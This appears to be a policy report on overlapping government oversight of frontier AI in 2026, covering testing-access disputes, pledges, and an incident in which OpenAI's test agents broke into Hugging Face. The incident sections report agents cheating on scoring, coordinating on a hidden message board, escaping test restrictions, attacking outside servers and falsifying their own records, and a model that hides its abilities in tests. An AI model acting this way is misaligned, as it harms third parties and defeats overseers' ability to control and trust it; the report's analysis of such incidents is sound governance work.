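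## What happens when several governments want to oversee the same model?

Developers often launch a frontier model in many countries at once, so several governments may want to examine it in the same few weeks. No treaty sets the order. The United States has the strongest position, because most leading developers are American and the US government can restrict their exports. The EU can enforce its own law on models sold in Europe. Britain has a respected testing institute, but it needs the developers' consent and, as became clear in September 2026, the White House's tolerance.

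### The American request of September 2026

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that a senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

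Both companies appear to have complied, though neither replied when Kelly asked for confirmation. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

When a company has fixed its launch date, the second tester gets only the time the first leaves. The request, which on its face concerned only the order of testing, therefore apparently left AISI no time to test the models before launch. AISI could still examine them once they were on sale, but that was too late to influence the launch.

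The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier work. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment, including with Anthropic over Mythos. American agencies may have finished earlier reviews quickly enough for AISI to follow, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

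On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without running into trouble with the White House, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives commented. In November AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, so at least one company had resumed sharing.

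### Why the companies would comply

The request had no obvious legal force, but the administration had shown in June that it could restrict who used a developer's model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies involved in AI talks between the United States and China, describes the June export order as barring "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials feared that foreign adversaries would bypass the model's safeguards. Read literally, such an order would also bar AISI's British staff. AISI can offer a developer useful tests and some credibility, but these matter less to the developer than being free to sell its model.

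There was a reasonable security argument for the American position. Each tester that receives an unreleased model with its safeguards off creates another opportunity for someone to steal the model or for it to cause harm, and AISI had already had its testing accident in July. But the official gave the companies' nationality as the reason, which better security at AISI could not change.

The dispute also showed that Britain's AISI could have a good understanding with its American counterpart, CAISI, and still lose access because of a decision made elsewhere in Washington. The two institutes had agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, but the request came from another office. The Asia Society analysis describes a "major power play" by the cyber director's office to lead on frontier models, although that office mainly coordinates network defence.

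### Why Britain has not made testing compulsory

The British government's position hardened against mandatory testing before release during the autumn. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 23 September, the day after the three launches, Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

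Reynolds's main argument against a UK AI law was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone, since much of the AI race is between the United States and China. He said that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Constantin (2026) adds a narrower worry, which the Guardian attributed to officials, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

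The fear that British customers would lose products is separate from the fear that AISI would lose early access to models. The September dispute weakens the second fear, because AISI lost early access when there was no law for anyone to object to. A law might still make AISI's position worse by giving companies a reason of their own to limit its access.

The EU is the closest comparison for products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice instead of leaving its market, despite the Commission's powers. But the EU has several times Britain's population and does not make developers wait for an official test, so its experience is only partial evidence of what companies would do if Britain required one.

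Suppose Britain banned the sale of any frontier model that AISI had not tested, and the White House then repeated its September request. The developer could not launch in Britain until the American agencies had finished and AISI had run its own test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so its part of the delay could be short, but Washington would control the rest. British companies would have to wait, including those that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their software before attackers did. This delay is the strongest argument for Reynolds's caution, and it applies even if no developer threatens to leave.

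Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That answers the objection to acting alone, since countries routinely regulate products made elsewhere. The committee accepted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. It recommended both domestic legislation and an international convention, and wants Britain to pursue the convention during its G20 presidency in 2027. Reynolds, by contrast, treated the need for international action as a reason against a national law.

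Byrne has allies. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. In the week before the interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI, and accepts that sector regulators can handle some uses of AI but also wants compulsory testing of the most powerful models.

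*Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the minister's view that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences. Britain could do much of that without any developer's consent. Stronger defences would help against attackers using any model, including a foreign one that AISI never examined, but ministers would still not know what the next model can do.

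Reynolds is right that a British law could not guarantee early access, but he has not shown that the voluntary system protects it either. The risk also depends on what the law requires. A duty to report serious incidents, another of the gaps the committee identified, would give developers little new reason to avoid Britain, because California and the EU already impose one. A ban on selling untested models would be much riskier.

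### China's compulsory filing

During a House of Lords debate in January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a peer complained that Britain lagged behind "even China's regulation of public-facing generative AI". Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company in China must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The law calls this a filing, but it works much like an approval because the company has to wait for the regulator to accept it.

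Most of the checks concern the service's output. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of people's rights. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

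The standard advises companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these risks. A separate Chinese safety framework also names nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. The Asia Society analysis nevertheless concludes that Beijing lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

The filing rules also don't cover a company's internal use of a model or services offered only abroad. The Chinese developer of an open-weight model would have to file its public chatbot in China, but the rules would not cover an American's use of the downloaded weights. The model could also pass every test question about politics and still be very good at hacking. China's regulator has more routine power over a launch than the AI Office, AISI or CAISI, but the filing would not normally reveal the capabilities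 that worry those three bodies most.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

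The promise to share alerts is the more useful of the two. If a signatory kept quiet about a serious incident for months, others could fairly accuse it of breaking the promise, whereas a company that skipped outside testing could answer that testing had not been appropriate.

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December. King Charles had invited the participants to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the ten principles commit developers to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. They also cover fairness, prudence, human dignity and the environment.

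LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. A breach would also be difficult to prove because the principles are so general. For instance, OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra after disclosing that the model can hide its abilities in tests. Readers might disagree about whether selling such a model violates "transparent by design" or whether the disclosure satisfies it.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House agreed with major developers in September, is easier to check because it sets deadlines. Companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline, but outsiders will be able to tell that it has. Neither the Paris Call nor the Dumfries House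 Principles seems to set such deadlines or specify which government should test a model first.

### Polycentric governance

Political scientists call a system polycentric when it has several partly independent centres of authority. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea to defend the many small, overlapping governments in American metropolitan areas against reformers who wanted to merge them. Elinor Ostrom later tested it on police forces. She compared small and large departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no large one that consistently did better at direct services such as patrols, although crime laboratories and training did benefit from a larger scale. Her findings supported matching the size of an organisation to its task, which sometimes means having organisations of several sizes at once.

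In her best-known work, she studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without exhausting them. In the arrangements that lasted, users usually helped make the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Higher governments usually recognised the community's right to make rules. In larger systems, local groups belonged to wider ones that handled problems too big for any one village.

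Ostrom did not think that more centres of authority always meant better results. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she listed problems such as inconsistent policies, free riding, gaming of the rules and "leakage", in which a harmful activity moves to a place with weaker rules. All of these could arise when several governments oversee the same frontier model.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to frontier AI. They start from the problem that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors', and that countries are in the same position. They propose that each centre use the power it already has, and do not expect a single authority to solve the problem. A developer can publish who can stop a release, a government can demand the same information before it buys a model, a legislature can attach conditions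 to military budgets, and investors can press the companies they own.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps, each stronger than the last. Publication comes first because one company can do it without waiting for others or revealing how its models work. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and a law would make that power last. Almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they studied, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, began as one rule adopted by one party. They also point out that rivals can check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they let inspectors onto each other's missile sites in 1987.

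These are analogies, and the paper acknowledges that theory does not show that its measures would work. One weakness in the comparison with Ostrom's communities is that a developer can hide a model inside its own buildings for months, and much of the harm from a bad release may fall on strangers. A farmer can often see whether a neighbour is taking too much water, and will suffer if the canal runs dry. Polycentric oversight of AI therefore needs some way to give outsiders access, which the farmers mostly had already.

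### Does a second authority help when the first fails?

One argument for overlap is that a second authority can catch what the first misses or suppresses. The American testers have come under political pressure. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, who had previously worked at Anthropic, after four days. The Asia Society analysis reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause publishing its model evaluations. The pause cannot have been complete, because CAISI and AISI reported jointly on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence.

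AISI answers to a different government than CAISI does. It published its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra in September and its results from the hardened network in December, and Americans could read both. Overlapping oversight therefore helped keep information public when CAISI had less freedom to publish.

It has done less to prevent bad releases, because AISI's Astra finding came after the launch. The September request showed that the White House could block the backup tester as well as influence its own tester. AISI lacks the recognised right to act that the lasting communities Ostrom studied had. The EU's AI Office has that right in law, but it might not receive a developer's report until launch day.

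Two testers can also make the same mistake. A model that recognises tests and hides what it can do may fool CAISI and AISI in much the same way. A second test is more valuable when it uses a different method or draws on different evidence than when it repeats the first team's work.

### Playing authorities off against each other

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the opposite danger when it wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Its possible questions included what prevents competition between companies, or between countries, from causing a race to the bottom in safety (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

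The evidence so far is clearer about governments than about developers. The White House used its influence over American companies to put its own testers ahead of Britain's. Britain then declined to legislate, partly because it feared losing those companies' models. Reports of Reynolds's interview mention no developer that had threatened to withdraw, so the possibility of withdrawal alone seems to have influenced policy.

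Developers choose which voluntary schemes to join. Meta stayed out of the EU code and the Paris Call, while Google skipped the Paris Call but signed the Dumfries House Principles. There is no sign, however, that OpenAI or Anthropic sought the White House's request, or used one government's approval to avoid legal duties to another. The choice of scheme matters less where a law applies, since Google was still subject to the AI Act after skipping the Paris Call.

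Joint testing would remove one source of conflict. When the American and British institutes tested models together in 2024, neither had to wait for the other. Banking has a more lasting arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Basel Committee brings together supervisors from 28 jurisdictions to set common standards, while national authorities remain largely responsible for regulating banks. Those supervisors have legal powers at home. AISI could join a similar body for AI as an expert tester, but still nobody in Britain would have the power to enforce the standards on a frontier developer.

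## How did developers and authorities respond when AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public a day after it linked the attack to its agents, but some of its staff had seen agents getting round their restrictions almost two months earlier. American states and the European Commission began asking questions within weeks. By early December, California had sued OpenAI and the Commission was preparing formal investigations, but it remained unclear whether any law had required OpenAI to report the attack.

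### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and planned for each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with full safeguards, also took part.

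Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information about the test. According to the technical report OpenAI published, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

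### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet against OpenAI's rules; an internal team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing after repairs |
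| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | Outside investigators start work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports |
| Early September | News outlets report the first EU information requests and a California investigation |
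| 14 October | Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received EU requests |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the EU is preparing formal investigations |

*Main dates, from OpenAI, METR, the California attorney general and press reports.*

OpenAI's most damaging mistake was probably made on 27 June, when staff who had traced the alert to agents using an internal service to communicate and move around the network advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July OpenAI repaired the service, which also wiped the message board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand what the board meant. Agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, concluded that fixing individual flaws is no longer enough if a system can find another way to repeat the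 same behaviour.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI then moved faster. It stopped the test, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, although it found another copy on 29 July. At the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also changed its rule for the most severe alerts, so that staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so a rule like this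 would have made a pause more likely if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

OpenAI also concluded that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had not been running monitors on these tests. This conclusion may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI improved them during its review using what it had learned from the incident. Küsters similarly argued that recognising bad reasoning in a known case is much easier than finding it among millions of records as they arrive.

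### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

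In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to get test solutions from Hugging Face, but METR later found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected a grader to check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, which excluded earlier episodes in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often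 unreliable, to read the records.

METR investigates by invitation, and it also disclosed that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in next time. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. The public has an independent account of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but depends on OpenAI for what its staff knew and decided. According to The Decoder, METR had called in late July for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' work.

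### Did American law require a report?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the incident against the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three define a "critical safety incident" the same way, and California's law was already in force in July.

Three of the four kinds of incident require injury, death or very large damage, none of which occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. Arnold and Llerena worked through its conditions:

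- The model must have used deception against its developer. This was uncertain in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking of set targets, not attacks on a real company.
- The incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited losses and injured nobody.

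METR's findings a month later strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive. Agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. The findings are weaker evidence for the last condition, an increased risk of catastrophe. California could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack raised that risk, while OpenAI could answer that a limited theft of data is far from mass casualties.

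A duty to report would have added little in this case. California allows 15 days, and OpenAI told the public within two days of the alert on 19 July. Arnold and Llerena also noted that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI's duty to follow its own published framework may matter more. If its handling of the test broke that framework, California could penalise the company even if the incident was not reportable. That would depend on what the framework promised about containing models during tests.

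No federal law required a report of the break-in. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down powerful systems and give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. OpenAI already had the ability to stop its test in June, but its staff saw no need to. The emergency powers would have helped only if someone had told federal officials what was happening.

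UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter, an expert at the business school, warning that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena saw a risk in voluntary reporting, because a company that discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. They suggested requiring reports on a wider range of events, making each report easy to file, and letting companies pool and anonymise some reports. This would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, but a company that had caused serious harm would still have reasons to report as little as possible.

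### Does the AI Act reach a test?

On a narrow reading, the EU AI Act does not cover the incident. Küsters pointed to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Since OpenAI never released the research model, Küsters thought the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but in the Act that phrase means planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to involve Hugging Face.

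On the wider reading, the incident could reveal a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the European Commission's plans had described this possibility to Bloomberg. The Commission has also stated that the Act requires developers to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before selling them in the EU. Developers can hardly do this without tests, so the Act must cover at least some of what happens before release.

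The narrow reading is stronger for the research model, which had no release to prepare for, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling and for which it had duties on risks and security. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data to where the public could see it. OpenAI could argue that the tested version, which had reduced safeguards, was not the product on the market, but no court has decided whether that distinction matters.

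Anthropic faces the same question because one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the two companies' cases together as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape their test environments.

A related episode shows how unclear the rules are in practice. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* later reported that the company had sent the Commission an incident report. A spokesperson would not say when it was filed, and neither side explained which duty it was meant to satisfy.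 OpenAI may have believed it had to report, or it may have filed as a precaution.

### Requests, subpoenas and lawsuits

The attack came about three weeks before the Commission could start fining developers. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

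Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first requests for information on 9 September. The Commission asked developers, among other things, how they protected models from theft by people or other AI systems. It did not name the recipients. Constantin reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

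Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. By December the Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU. Formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. An investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position on the research exemption, a decision it could put off while it was only requesting information.

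American states relied mostly on older powers. In August a coalition of about 15 states, led by Iowa's attorney general, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its documents. Forkast reported that the letter covered unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warned of court sanctions if evidence disappeared. Alabama later sent a subpoena. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released". If OpenAI's account is right, that was a mistake, and the European dispute depends on whether the model was released.

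California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had another source of leverage in a binding agreement with OpenAI. He had approved the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for the agreement, which included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened an investigation by early September and sued on 16 November.

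The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges at least 80 cyber incidents and calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable. These are allegations, but OpenAI's own timeline gives them some support, since staff had seen agents on the internet in May. The suit could also produce evidence of what managers knew, a question METR had no mandate to examine.

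California was not the first to go to court. By 19 October Bot Mutiny's tracker of OpenAI's agents already listed a "Hugging Face lawsuit".

### The coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) appeared on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It argues that developers plan in detail how to prevent a disaster but plan much less for how they and others would respond to one. Developers' safety frameworks contain little about what other companies, cloud providers or governments should do once something has gone wrong.

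Mengesha explains this with the economics of public goods. A developer that pays for an emergency team and regular drills bears the cost and the delay, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Each company therefore has a reason to spend too little and hope that others will spend more. Companies also prefer vague plans, because a published promise to stop limits their freedom later. Uncertainty makes the underspending worse, since people in experiments based on climate change contributed much less to preventing a shared disaster when they did not know how much would be enough.

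Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies each file "if-then" plans with a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's network, and each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company with a good plan might get easier access to government contracts, and one that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

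The proposed registry is modeled partly on public health, where international rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents are harder to classify than disease outbreaks or nuclear accidents. The economic argument also only partly fits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's failure to stop its test in June happened inside one company, which has since faced research delays and legal trouble as a result. The argument fits Hugging Face better, since it was harmed by a risk it could not reduce at the source.

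### An early-warning system modelled on banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for models that companies use internally, with one layer for sharing warnings and another for adjusting safeguards. The system borrows from the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators learned that checking banks one at a time could miss a danger building up across the sector.

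Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report warnings in a standard format to a government clearinghouse. Officials would rank the reports by severity and pass them to groups of specialists in cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or model theft. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond, for instance by cutting a system off from the network. The plan would start as a voluntary pilot, because no American agency has the power to demand such reports.

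The safeguards work like bank capital. A bank with riskier loans must hold more capital, and a company with a riskier model would have to isolate it more strictly, test it for longer or deploy it more slowly. Mehta suggests three measures:

- The potential damage is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act and R is how many people and systems it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1.
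- The amount of testing is the number of expert hours, with less weight for testers who are less independent or have less access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours of fully independent testing through an ordinary public interface would count as 20.
- The robustness score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1.

The rules would tighten for everyone when capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry.

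The Hugging Face attack exposes a weakness in the first measure. If two models have the same C and A, but one is widely used with an R of 0.8 and the other is in a sealed test with an R of 0.01, the sealed model scores 80 times lower. OpenAI's research model was supposed to be sealed, so it could have received a low score while its agents were already on the internet. Mehta foresaw part of the problem and would set a minimum R for very capable models. The score would also rise if a model's reach grew, but only if somebody noticed and reported the change.

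### Which delays would the proposals have shortened?

The longest delay before the attack was inside OpenAI. Almost eight weeks passed between 26 May, when agents reached the internet, and 20 July, when the company linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose OpenAI had filed a plan with Mengesha's registry to stop the test and inform the head of security if an agent got onto the internet without permission. A firm rule like this would probably have changed the staff's decision on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, because they already had most of the facts they needed. It would have been less certain to work in May, because the team that noticed the problem would have had to recognise that the rule applied. The registry could not have enforced the plan without finding out about the incident.

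Mehta's clearinghouse might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery of the link. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its internal service on 5 July, and Hugging Face had sent in its evidence, officials could have compared the two by 16 or 17 July. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters, which an earlier match might have prevented. A scheme limited to frontier developers would have missed the match, because it would not have included Hugging Face.

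The outside investigation began eight days after OpenAI's disclosure and took another four weeks. A plan that named the investigators and the records they would receive could have saved most of those eight days. With such a plan, METR also might not have needed to return in mid-August for a more complete set of records. The investigators would still have needed time to read more than a thousand very long records.

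Neither proposal would have done much to shorten the Commission's delay, which seems to come partly from doubt about the law. If the AI Office had filed its own plan for responding to an attack during a test, officials would have had to decide beforehand whether they thought the AI Act applied, but only the courts or new legislation can settle that question. California took almost four months to sue, including at least ten weeks after it opened its investigation. Reports to a clearinghouse could have given the state evidence sooner, but if companies expected prosecutors to read them, they would probably write more cautiously, making the warnings less useful.

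## Can private auditors check developers on the public's behalf?

A private auditor can examine a developer's records, staff and unreleased models, then tell outsiders whether the company's safety claims are accurate. METR did part of this job at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Six American companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise doesn't stop a developer from choosing a friendly auditor, or from replacing one that finds too many problems. Several proposals would give a public body some control over who does the audits.

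### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), while Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The agreement is under 400 words long, according to New Vision (*What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

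The agreement asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
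3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised external testing in July 2023. The newer promise goes further by requiring the auditor to examine the company's controls as well as its models, and to report to directors who do not run the company day to day.

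Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the agreement and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice and had held out against federal testing for months. Its willingness to write this agreement suggests the terms were comfortable for developers.

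The agreement has no penalties. Duball reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The December deadlines

The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some dates for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called "nonbinding".

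| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for building the technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum company standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | As a goal, a compliance review by a committee of independent directors |

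*The commitments, from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.*

A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December but does not need minimum standards for its controls until a month later, so an auditor that started work on 2 January might have only a roadmap to check. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the controls. A developer could sign a contract on 30 December for a two-week test of one model and still meet the hiring deadline.

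The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers. This could help the six companies settle on common standards, but it also puts an industry group between them and the officials following their progress.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked in November who audits the AI auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) described a "giant loophole" in the agreement. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if the government required accreditation, but her question is fair because the four points call for an "independent" auditor without defining independence or naming anyone who could judge it.

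### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

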